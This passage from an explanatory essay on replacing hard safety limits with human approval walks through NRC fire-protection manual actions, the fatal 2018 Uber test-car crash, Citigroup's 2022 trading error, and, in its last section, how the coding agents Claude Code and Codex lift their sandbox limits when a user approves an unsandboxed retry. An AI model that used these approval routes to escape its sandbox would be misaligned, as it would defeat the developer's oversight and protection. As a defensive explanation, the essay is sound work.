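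Public-interest groups objected from the other side. One commenter argued that human actions are not comparable to a barrier and that the NRC was accommodating owners who had broken the rules. POGO, commenting on an earlier draft of the criteria, called sending an employee into a plant during a fire a "suicide mission." That was an exaggeration, because the NRC expected operators to work in the same fire area as the fire only in rare cases. But operators might still have to pass through smoke, which can spread well beyond the fire.

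The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group critical of nuclear power, objected to manual actions only when they replaced part of defense in depth instead of adding to it. The NRC acknowledged that replacing a barrier with human action could increase risk, but it expected the increase to be minimal if the actions met its criteria. It also pointed out that plants would keep their other layers, which prevent fires and put them out. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether a system can lose one layer and still be safe enough if the remaining layers are good.

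The NRC never had to settle this, because it abandoned the rule for an administrative reason. The rule's main purpose was to reduce exemption requests, but industry commenters said many plants would need exemptions from its new suppression requirement. One estimated 20 for each reactor. In March 2006 the NRC withdrew the rule, saying it would not achieve its purpose (Federal Register, 2006). Two of the groups that had criticized manual actions agreed with the withdrawal.

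The NRC's cost estimates suggest that it badly misjudged the owners' response. In 2004 it estimated the proposal's total net benefit at about $14 million to $17 million. If the industry's figures were right, a single site could have spent more than that on sprinklers.

Owners who had relied on unapproved operator actions had six months to start correcting the problem and generally three years to finish. They could install the protection Appendix R required, provide a separate means of shutdown, adopt a newer, risk-based fire standard, or ask for an exemption.

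### Feasible and reliable actions

In October 2007, the NRC published the criteria it had developed for the failed rule in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), as guidance for the staff who would review exemption requests.

A manual action is feasible if operators can complete it in the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so consistently under the varying conditions a real fire might bring. One success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible, but not that it is reliable. When the NRC began work on the rule in 2003, its staff wrote that the overall increase in risk would be minimal if manual actions were feasible. By the later definition, that claim was far too generous, because a feasible action can still fail most of the time.

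The owner starts by working out how long the operators have before the fire does unacceptable damage. This has to cover everything they need to do:

time available ≥ time to diagnose the problem + time to act + allowance for delays

The action is feasible if the condition holds without the last term. That term is an allowance meant to make the action reliable. It covers problems a practice run may miss, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke, noise, or an operator being on the far side of the plant. It also covers differences between people, including their strength and how well they work in breathing apparatus.

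Suppose a crew needs 15 minutes in a practice run and the plant's engineers calculate that 20 are available. The action is feasible, but a six-minute delay would make it too late. In 2005 the NRC suggested that the time available should be at least twice the time the crew needs, or 30 minutes in this case. A panel of experts chose that factor because a search had found no relevant data. Industry commenters called it arbitrary and argued that their calculations of the available time were already cautious. In the 2007 guidance the NRC kept the factor of two only as an illustration. An owner could add time for each source of delay, or show that its existing estimates were cautious enough to cover them all.

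The plant must also have instruments that the fire will not disable, to show operators when an action is necessary, guide them as they carry it out and confirm that it has worked. For example, if the water level in part of the cooling system is falling because a valve has closed, the operators may have to find out which valve. The guidance distinguishes preventive actions, which operators take as soon as they have confirmed and located a fire, from reactive ones, which they take after they notice a change in the plant. Reactive actions require more from the instruments and more judgment from the operators.

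The equipment the operator needs must also survive the fire. A short circuit caused by fire can make a motor drive a valve so hard that nobody can turn it by hand afterwards. The same fire would then create the need for an operator and prevent the operator from moving the valve. A plant owner who considers the cable and the operator separately could easily miss this.

A plant must have enough qualified people on every shift to perform the manual actions, and they cannot have other duties during the fire. Someone fighting the fire, guarding the site or running the control room does not count toward that number. Without this condition, an owner could assign one person several emergency jobs that the person could do separately but not at the same time.

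Operators must have written procedures for the actions and training in them. Before an owner relies on an action, at least one randomly selected crew that normally works together has to demonstrate it under conditions as realistic as practical. Crews should repeat the demonstration periodically for complex actions, partly because the plant may have changed. If a crew cannot finish in time, the owner can change the procedure or add people. If that doesn't work, the owner has to find another form of protection, such as a barrier.

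These criteria are stricter than the usual reasons for trusting a human reviewer, because the owner has to test the people before relying on them. However, they do not produce a failure rate, whereas engineers in the process industry give numerical credit for a human response. Meeting the criteria also may not be enough for an exemption, since the NRC says an applicant should consider how the plant will maintain adequate defense in depth, including fire detection and automatic suppression.

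### The exemption for Indian Point

An owner who wants an exemption has to show that the exemption will not create an undue risk to the public and that special circumstances justify it. Unusually high costs can count as a special circumstance. The owner of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey mentioned the cost of modifications but did not support the claim, so the NRC left cost out of its review, as it explained in *Exelon Generation Company, LLC, Oyster Creek Nuclear Generating Station; Exemption* (2011). The agency then reviewed the technical case for relying on operators in 22 areas of the plant.

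The NRC's *Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2; Exemption* (2012) shows in more detail how the staff applied the criteria. In 2009 the plant's owner, Entergy, asked to rely on manual actions for fires in seven areas of Unit 2. The request listed 18 actions, one of which the NRC did not count as a manual action because operators could perform it from the control room. Another action required an operator to go back into a pump room an hour into the fire scenario and run a pump there.

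Entergy stated that all the actions were feasible and reliable, and it had tested them in the plant's simulator. But at the start of each exercise, the crew was told that there was a fire, or that a fire had caused the reactor to shut down. In a real fire, Entergy expected operators to act only once equipment started to fail or behave abnormally, not as soon as an alarm sounded. The exercises therefore tested whether crews could respond to a fire they knew about, but not whether they could recognize one, which is harder.

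Some parts of the plant lacked fire detectors, automatic suppression or both. The NRC staff thought operators were unlikely to identify a fire in those areas from failing equipment alone. If a pump lost power, for example, they might spend time looking for an ordinary electrical fault, which would be the more likely cause. Even once they suspected a fire, they would be slow to locate it. These delays mattered most for actions that operators had to finish within about 30 minutes. The staff cited the 2007 guidance, which calls for procedures that clearly describe the signs that should prompt a reactive action.

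The staff also asked three times how far apart the redundant trains were. Entergy gave the distance between the equipment and possible sources of fire, but not the distance between the trains, so the staff assumed there was effectively no separation.

Entergy also pointed to the plant's other defenses, including strict control of combustible materials. The staff noted that the main procedure for controlling combustibles did not cover one of the seven areas, because Entergy had said the area contained no safety-related systems. Yet it contained equipment for alternative shutdown and several cables for normal shutdown. Entergy replied that operators checked the area for combustibles on every shift, so this defense also relied on people.

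When operators had little time to complete a manual action, the NRC staff expected clearer procedures and stronger defense in depth in the area where the fire might start, though a weaker set of other protections might be enough if operators had plenty of time.

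## Uber's test car and its disabled emergency braking

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV, had factory-installed automatic emergency braking that switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber had also restricted hard braking by its own software. The company relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

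The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, took 20 months to finish its inquiry. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the final seconds before the collision in detail, because the car recorded both what its software did and where the operator was looking.

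### The safeguards that night

Volvo's system, called City Safety, warned the driver of an imminent collision and braked if the driver did not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists, and could avoid hitting them or reduce the force of the impact at speeds of up to 43 mph. Like a hard limit, it did not need anyone's approval to brake. It worked normally when a person drove the car, but it was inactive that night because Uber's software was in control.

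Uber's software could also brake, but it delayed braking in emergencies. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 meters per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or increasing the braking too abruptly. The software then held back the braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path. The operator could also take over during that second.

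If the hazard remained after the one-second delay, the software braked as hard as Uber allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

The NTSB found that the system did not alert the operator until the one-second suppression period ended. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* states instead that the alert came when suppression began.

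With the car's emergency braking disabled, Uber relied on the operator, whom the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. Uber told its operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, and it banned them from using phones. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the footage.

### The last six seconds

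| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "unknown object" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the classification to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes it to "unknown object", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
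| 1.2 | Changes it back to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path; recognizes an emergency and begins suppression | Looking down |
| About 1 | Suppression continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Ends suppression, sounds the alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The software took more than four seconds to detect the danger because of how it predicted movement. It used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them each time the object's classification changed, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

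The car traveled about 60 feet during the one-second suppression period. It was about 12 feet from Herzberg when the alert sounded. It hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Hard braking would have slowed the car even at that late stage, though perhaps not by much under Uber's settings. Dr. Humphreys, a University of Texas engineer, estimated that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in its last 1.3 seconds, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*. The NTSB later revised the 1.3 seconds to 1.2. The estimate implies strong braking from the start, but Uber's software limited increases in deceleration to 5 meters per second squared each second. At that rate, the car would have lost only about 8 mph in 1.2 seconds and hit Herzberg at about 35 mph.

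### The operator and automation complacency

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and the operator spent almost 11 of them (34%) looking down toward where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, during an earlier lap of the test route, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that operators used to monitor the system and record events, but its data showed that she had not touched it near the time of the crash.

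The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer drove the car toward a colleague standing in for Herzberg and saw the colleague from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver might not have seen Herzberg from that far away. But an operator who noticed her from less than half that distance would still have had time to brake.

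The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, in which a person monitors an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails. Studies have found it in pilots, air traffic controllers and people monitoring simulated industrial systems. Operators miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, like the inspectors who followed a reliable colleague. Uber's operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

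At first, this explanation does not seem to fit Uber's car, which often needed help. 12 News, citing *The New York Times*, reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per human intervention. Waymo, a competitor, reported about 5,600 miles per intervention in California. Since Uber's test route was 11.2 miles long, an operator might have had to step in about once a lap. The software had handed control back to the operator about 19 minutes before the crash.

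However, few of these failures led to a crash. Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and its car struck something in only two of them. In one of those, the operator had already taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Operators could therefore get used to correcting minor faults without ever facing a potentially fatal one.

Complacency does not excuse watching television at the wheel, which the NTSB called deliberate, but the problem was not limited to one employee. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, even though it usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. Three former operators described exhaustion, boredom and a false sense of security in an article collected by the AI Incident Database,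 an online archive of reports about AI failures. The NTSB found no evidence that fatigue contributed to this crash, but Uber had good reason to expect some operators to be inattentive.

### From two operators to one

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. The second person also identified abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the base, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

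Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, about five months before the crash. It had installed a tablet that made recording events simpler, and it said one operator per car let it run more cars. Fortune (2018), citing *The New York Times*, reported that some employees had safety concerns about the change.

Uber's explanation covers the second person's note-taking but doesn't address their ability to watch the road. A passenger might have seen Herzberg or told the operator to put the phone away. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy and given the remaining operator more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Removing the second person mattered more because Volvo's braking was off and Uber's own braking was restricted.

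Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, went further in a statement attached to the report. He wrote that Uber had dropped the observer partly because "everything was going so well", and called this automation complacency too. If he was right, the decision shows risk compensation by the people who design a system's safeguards. But Uber's stated reasons were the tablet and the wish to run more cars, so Landsberg seems to have inferred what the company was thinking.

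### What Volvo's system might have done

After the crash, Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded. Because Herzberg's exact movements were uncertain, it ran 20 versions with different walking speeds and angles. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The car could avoid her without stopping because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

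Volvo had an interest in a good result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also traveling at about 44 mph, slightly above the top speed at which the system was meant to help with pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organization, got a similar result when it recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

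By turning off City Safety, Uber lost braking that could have acted without the operator and a warning that could have helped her react sooner. The warning would have sounded while she was looking down, about a second and a half before she looked up on her own.

### Was the operator the reason for the missing braking?

The two gaps have different documented reasons. Uber and Volvo both said that City Safety was incompatible with Uber's software. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to choose between the systems if both sent braking commands. These problems would have existed even with nobody in the driver's seat. The operator's presence may have made driving without City Safety seem acceptable, but it was not the documented reason for turning the system off.

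The limits on Uber's own software are better evidence of control substitution. Uber introduced action suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* gives Uber's explanation that it had disabled emergency braking under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" and relied on the operator to intervene. Uber gave this explanation after the crash, so it is weaker evidence than a design document from the time would be.

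The fear of false alarms was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier incidents, another vehicle had rear-ended Uber's car. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of those crashes, but more needless braking would probably have led to more rear-end crashes. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a maneuver could make technical sense in a system still under development. It objected to combining this suppression with a design that did not brake hard when a collision had become unavoidable.

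The NTSB concluded that by disabling City Safety, Uber had "removed a layer of safety redundancy" without fully replacing what the system could do. It added that the danger of removing one layer depends on how good the others are. Uber's other layers were software that could not reliably predict where a pedestrian was going and a single operator whom the company rarely checked.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objected that this list omits the faults of the driving system, including the one-second delay, which it called "a feature, not a bug". The criticism is fair, although the NTSB did fault the braking design and the loss of City Safety in its detailed findings.

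Uber broke no federal safety standard by turning City Safety off, because none required such a system. Arizona required very little of companies testing self-driving cars, and even less when a person was in the car. Under an order the governor signed 17 days before the crash, a company testing an empty car had to state in writing that the car could reach a reasonably safe condition, such as a complete stop, if its driving system failed. Companies with an operator on board were exempt, and Uber did not make the statement. Arizona had no process for checking these statements, so the exemption probably made little practical difference.

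### What Uber changed after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. Its internal review recommended an independent system that would brake automatically in common situations where a collision was imminent. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, City Safety's warning and braking stayed on while Uber's software drove. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system would take priority when both commanded the car to brake.

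Uber also shortened the action suppression delay in stages, then removed it. The software could now brake hard to make a crash less severe as well as to prevent one, and deceleration could build up four times as quickly. With the same maximum deceleration as before, the faster buildup would have let the car slow by about 16 mph in the last 1.2 seconds instead of 8. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit Herzberg.

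Uber strengthened human review at the same time. It put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two hours. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.

The repairs to City Safety suggest that Uber could have used Volvo's braking alongside its own software from the start. Both conflicts had engineering solutions, and Uber had them working within nine months. Finding them earlier would have taken time and money, and perhaps delayed the tests.

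Uber may not have been able to do without action suppression in March 2018. The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing it, but by then it was testing better software on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Without suppression, the earlier software, which drove at up to 45 mph, might have braked needlessly far more often. Uber could still have reduced the risk by testing at lower speeds and keeping the second operator until the software was good enough to brake on its own.

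## Citigroup's trading error and the warnings a trader could dismiss

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order worth $444 billion. Automated limits cancelled more than half of it. The trader dismissed hundreds of warnings about the rest, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order.

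Two British regulators investigated the error and fined the bank's London subsidiary in May 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees their financial soundness. The order had triggered both warnings that the trader could override and blocks that the trader could not, so the case allows a direct comparison of the two.

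### How $58 million became $444 billion

The trader's desk sold clients products that track share prices, then traded the underlying shares to offset the bank's risk. A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index that morning, so the trader set out to sell a basket of European shares. One tool for building such baskets was unavailable, and the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system.

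The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked the value in a field that normally multiplies the number of units by the index's previous closing price. The price feed was down, so the system used minus one as the price and the field displayed −58,000,000, the value the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

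### A pop-up with 711 messages

The order system used soft blocks, which are warnings the trader can override, and hard blocks, which cancel the order outright. A soft block adds an approval step, and in this case the trader approving the order was the one who had entered it wrongly.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up appeared with 711 messages. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks and the rest as soft warnings. The pop-up mixed both kinds in one list and displayed 18 lines at a time. The trader could click either "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the other 693 messages, and chose the override.

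One soft block triggered when the total value of a basket exceeded $100 million. Its message was at the bottom of the list and did not give the total, because the system had no index price from which to calculate it. The missing price therefore undermined both the trader's own check and the warning that should have backed it up.

The FCA criticized the pop-up's design and argued that a good design would make traders pause and review the order. However, the trader clicked "OK" on the next pop-up, which was much simpler. It was headed "Final Trade Confirmation" and gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion. Better design might still have helped, but this short message with the correct value did not stop the trader.

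Habit may partly explain why the trader dismissed the warnings. After a smaller error in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said that traders often got the system's limit warnings because of problems with market data and price limits. Users of coding agents get similarly frequent approval prompts. Citigroup's internal auditors also reported in 2020 that managers in a related business did not monitor how traders overrode soft blocks in this order system, so the bank could not easily tell whether the warnings worked.

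### What stopped most of the order

The order passed through several automated controls before and during trading:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

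The trading system used an algorithm that split the accepted orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. This probably did as much as any limit to keep the sales down to $1.4 billion, because it left time for someone to notice the error. Even so, the sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a major index of European shares within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

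The hard blocks let $196 billion through because they applied to each stock separately. They cancelled any order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares of a single stock. With 349 stocks in the basket, the $2 billion limit allowed a total of up to $698 billion. Citigroup cut that limit to $250 million three days after the error, but this alone would still allow up to $87 billion. On May 13, the bank made a more important repair by adding a hard block that cancels any basket worth more than $4 billion.

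That block would have stopped the whole order, but it would not stop every typing error. If a trader added a zero and entered $580 million instead of $58 million, the order would be far below the $4 billion limit and only a soft warning would flag it. The bank presumably set the limit that high to leave room for large genuine trades.

### The monitors who did not intervene

Citigroup also had people watching trades as they happened. The team that normally monitored the London desk's orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over, eight minutes before the error, to a desk that usually watched outside clients' orders. Within six seconds of the start of trading, that second desk's screens had 284 alerts, each for an order of more than $25 million. The alerts clearly showed that all the orders came from one trader.

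The covering desk did not pass the alerts on. When the market fell, it called other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause while answering clients' questions about the fall. It did not learn that Citigroup was involved until a senior manager said so, after the trader had cancelled the order.

Another team watched for signs of disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

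The trader found the error after opening a risk report at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. They expected the report to show that the bank stood to gain from rising prices on about $1.1 billion of shares. Instead it showed an $800 million bet on falling prices that was growing quickly. It took the trader several attempts to cancel the order.

### Why the basket limit was missing

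Citigroup had never installed a hard block on total basket value in its European desk's version of the order system, although its New York desk had used one since May 2013. The bank also had a hard block on orders very large compared with a stock's usual daily trading, but did not apply it to orders sent through its trading algorithms. Either block would have stopped the entire basket.

Other limits were too loose. The regulators judged the limit of $2 billion per stock too high to be effective. Citigroup had also weakened a control that suspends trading in a stock when its price moves too far. The bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review the change until after the error. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

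Neither regulator found that Citigroup had left out the basket limit because it expected people to catch mistakes. The FCA treated the breaches as negligent or inadvertent. The PRA called the bank "over reliant on manual processes and workarounds", but it did not give this as the reason for the missing block, and its examples were tasks such as pricing and booking trades, often in spreadsheets.

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that Citigroup relied on people. Of the 31 controls that internal auditors tested in the business in 2020, 28 were manual. In January 2022, the PRA told Citigroup that the bank's review of its own trading controls had failed to address how far it used preventive controls compared with manual ones. The bank may therefore have seen less need for a hard block, but it may also have just failed to copy a setting from New York to London. The case shows what can happen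 when a firm relies on people where there should be a hard limit, but it does not establish that Citigroup deliberately substituted one for the other.

The PRA did document one case in which the bank deliberately replaced one automated check with another. In January 2021 the business asked its technology team to switch off some checks in the software that routes orders to exchanges, because another system already performed them. A bug also switched off three other controls, including one that detects duplicate orders. In May the software generated more than a million orders for a single stock, at about 600 a second, until staff stopped it by hand. An exchange noticed the problem first. Citigroup's monitors received no alert because the control that would have sent one was off. The PRA found that the bank tested its controls only one system at a time, rather than testing the systems together.

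The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine covered four years of weak trading controls as well as the error.

### The US market access rule

In the United States, brokers must check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted this requirement, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply by July 2011.

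The rule was mainly a response to brokers who let customers such as hedge funds trade electronically under the broker's name. In an arrangement known as naked access, customers sent orders straight to the exchange without any check by the broker. Some brokers took the customer's word that it had its own controls. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

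The rule requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, including total limits for each customer and for the broker itself. The controls must also reject orders that seem to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

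According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker can rely on manual checks only for orders that people handle entirely by hand, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone and writes on a paper ticket. If any electronic system helps carry out the trade, the checks must be automated. The staff also rejected letting a bad order through and quickly cancelling it, since the order might trade first. By that standard, monitors like Citigroup's can supplement a limit but cannot replace it.

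The British rules that Citigroup broke are worded more generally, but they also require suitable trading limits and systems that prevent mistaken orders, so a gap in British regulation did not cause the bank's failure. Neither British regulator said that the US rule was the reason for New York's basket limit, which the bank introduced nearly two years after US brokers had to comply with it.

### Legitimate trades and adjustable limits

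Firms that commented on the SEC's proposal worried that rigid blocks would stop legitimate trades. One warned that a filter for duplicate orders could reject orders that only looked like duplicates. Others objected to counting every order toward a broker's limit, because in some trading strategies only a few of the many orders placed result in a trade. They feared counting them all would reduce trading and make it harder for others to buy and sell.

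The SEC kept the requirement to count orders as brokers enter them, because losses can build up too quickly to wait for completed trades. But it let brokers discount orders that were unlikely to go through, if they had a sound model and kept checking its accuracy. For example, a firm that usually completes 5% of its orders might count $100 million of new orders as $5 million. The SEC also let each broker set its limits to suit its customers and their trading patterns.

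A broker's authorized staff can also change a limit. Customers may not, because a customer who controlled the limit would in effect be "policing itself". If a limit blocks an order, the SEC's staff allow the broker to raise the limit where appropriate, provided the broker follows its supervisory procedures and records the reason. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, recommends a process for approving temporary increases and then restoring the original limit. FINRA has found firms that neither had increases approved nor restored the original limit afterward.

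US brokers can still use soft blocks alongside the required limits. FINRA recommends that staff write down why they released an order and that a supervisor separately review those reasons. At Citigroup, the trader could override hundreds of warnings with one click, without explaining why.

The approval process matters because a hard block gives little protection if traders can raise the threshold themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of Citigroup made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients, without knowing they needed approval or getting it. Only 31 of the changes raised the maximum, but nobody outside the desk had agreed to those increases.

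A temporary increase would also suit the company whose payment cap blocks a genuine $14,000 invoice every few weeks. Someone other than the manager who approves payments could raise the cap from $10,000 to $25,000 for a day and record the reason, and the software could restore the original cap overnight. This would take a little of that person's time for each large invoice, but the software would still block a forged $60,000 invoice even if the manager approved it.

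## Coding agents whose sandbox opens on approval

Traders could override some limits in Citigroup's order system but not others. In a coding agent, the settings can determine whether the user can override a given limit. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write software on a developer's computer, where they edit files and run commands such as builds and tests. Both can run these commands in a sandbox, which the operating system enforces and which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. When a command needs something beyond those limits, the agent can ask the user to let it run outside the sandbox. If the user agrees, the sandbox no longer limits that command, so control substitution happens one action at a time.

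### What the sandboxes limit

Codex's sandbox is on by default. Commands can normally change files only in the project's folder and in temporary folders, and they have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Anthropic documents similar limits for it, except that a command can reach a new network address once someone approves that address. Commands can still read most files on the computer, including any that hold passwords or access keys, unless someone blocks those files. The sandbox covers only shell commands, which a developer would otherwise type into a terminal. The agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it, under separate permission rules that determine when the user gets an approval prompt.

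### One build, two kinds of approval

Suppose a developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox and asks the agent to build a program that requires downloading a software library. The download request goes through a proxy that checks each address against a list of allowed ones. The library's address is not on the list, so the developer gets a prompt and chooses "Yes". Commands can now reach that address for the rest of the session, but they still run in the sandbox and cannot contact other unapproved addresses or change files elsewhere on the computer.

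The tests then need data from a company database. Most programs that connect to databases do not use the proxy, so the connection fails even if the developer has allowed the database's address. Claude sees the error and asks to run the tests again without the sandbox. The developer approves the prompt, titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)", and the tests now run with the developer's own access to files and the network.

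The tests needed one connection, but the approval removed every sandbox limit on them. If one of the program's libraries contains malicious code, the sandbox will no longer stop that code from changing the developer's other files or sending data to a stranger. The developer may not see this risk in a prompt to run some tests. Anthropic notes that the sandbox holds even if a command does more than its name suggests, but this approval removes that protection. The next command starts inside the sandbox again, but that does not undo any damage the tests have done.

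Codex users face the second kind of approval sooner, because Codex's default sandbox has no network access and even the download needs permission. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the file and network rules do not govern approved requests to leave the sandbox. The user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, so one approval may lift the restrictions for many commands.

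According to their documentation, both products lift the sandbox limit because someone has approved it. The agent asks for approval because a tool is incompatible or a connection is missing, but when the user is the reviewer, the command stays in the sandbox until the user agrees. The link between approval and the lifted limit is much clearer than the one between Citigroup's monitors and its missing basket limit.

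### Settings that decide who can waive the limit

Claude Code has several permission modes, which determine what the agent may do without asking. Codex has a sandbox mode, which determines what a command can reach, and a separate approval policy, which determines when the agent has to ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the main approval options, including "on-request", where the agent asks before it crosses the sandbox boundary, and "never", where it does not ask.

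| Setting | What happens when a command needs to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual or acceptEdits mode | The user decides |
| Claude Code, auto mode | A separate AI model decides |
| Claude Code, dontAsk mode | Claude Code refuses |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions mode | The command runs outside without a prompt |
| Claude Code, unsandboxed retries disabled | The command stays inside, whatever the mode |
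| Codex, workspace sandbox, "on-request" | The user or a reviewing agent decides |
| Codex, workspace sandbox, "never" | The command stays inside |
| Codex, full access, "never" | There is no sandbox to leave |

Codex's "never" policy can make a system much stricter or much looser. With the sandbox on, the agent cannot go beyond its limits during a task, because no prompt appears for anyone to approve an exception. With full access, the agent runs with neither a sandbox nor a reviewer. According to OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language page on permissions, the company recommends against that combination, and users of its desktop app must enable full access in the settings before they can select it.

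When `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is set to false, Claude Code ignores any request to rerun a command outside the sandbox. Commands already on the list of exceptions still run outside it. The developer can also run a blocked command in a terminal, but that takes more deliberate effort than approving a prompt.

Without this setting, a command can leave the sandbox even though nobody has reviewed that request. A user who is tired of prompts might write a rule that always allows a certain command, perhaps meaning only to skip a routine question. The same rule also approves running that command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. A second rule, which takes precedence over the first, can restore the prompt for unsandboxed retries.

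Who controls the setting also matters. A developer who disables unsandboxed retries in personal settings can enable them again, much as traders in one part of Citigroup could raise their own maximum trade values. If the company disables them in centrally managed settings, the developer cannot reverse the choice. Claude Code then also ignores settings in a project's files that would loosen the sandbox, which is useful when the project comes from a stranger. Developers can no longer let a command out of the sandbox by approving a prompt, but they can still exempt commands in their personal settings.

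### What happens when the sandbox cannot start

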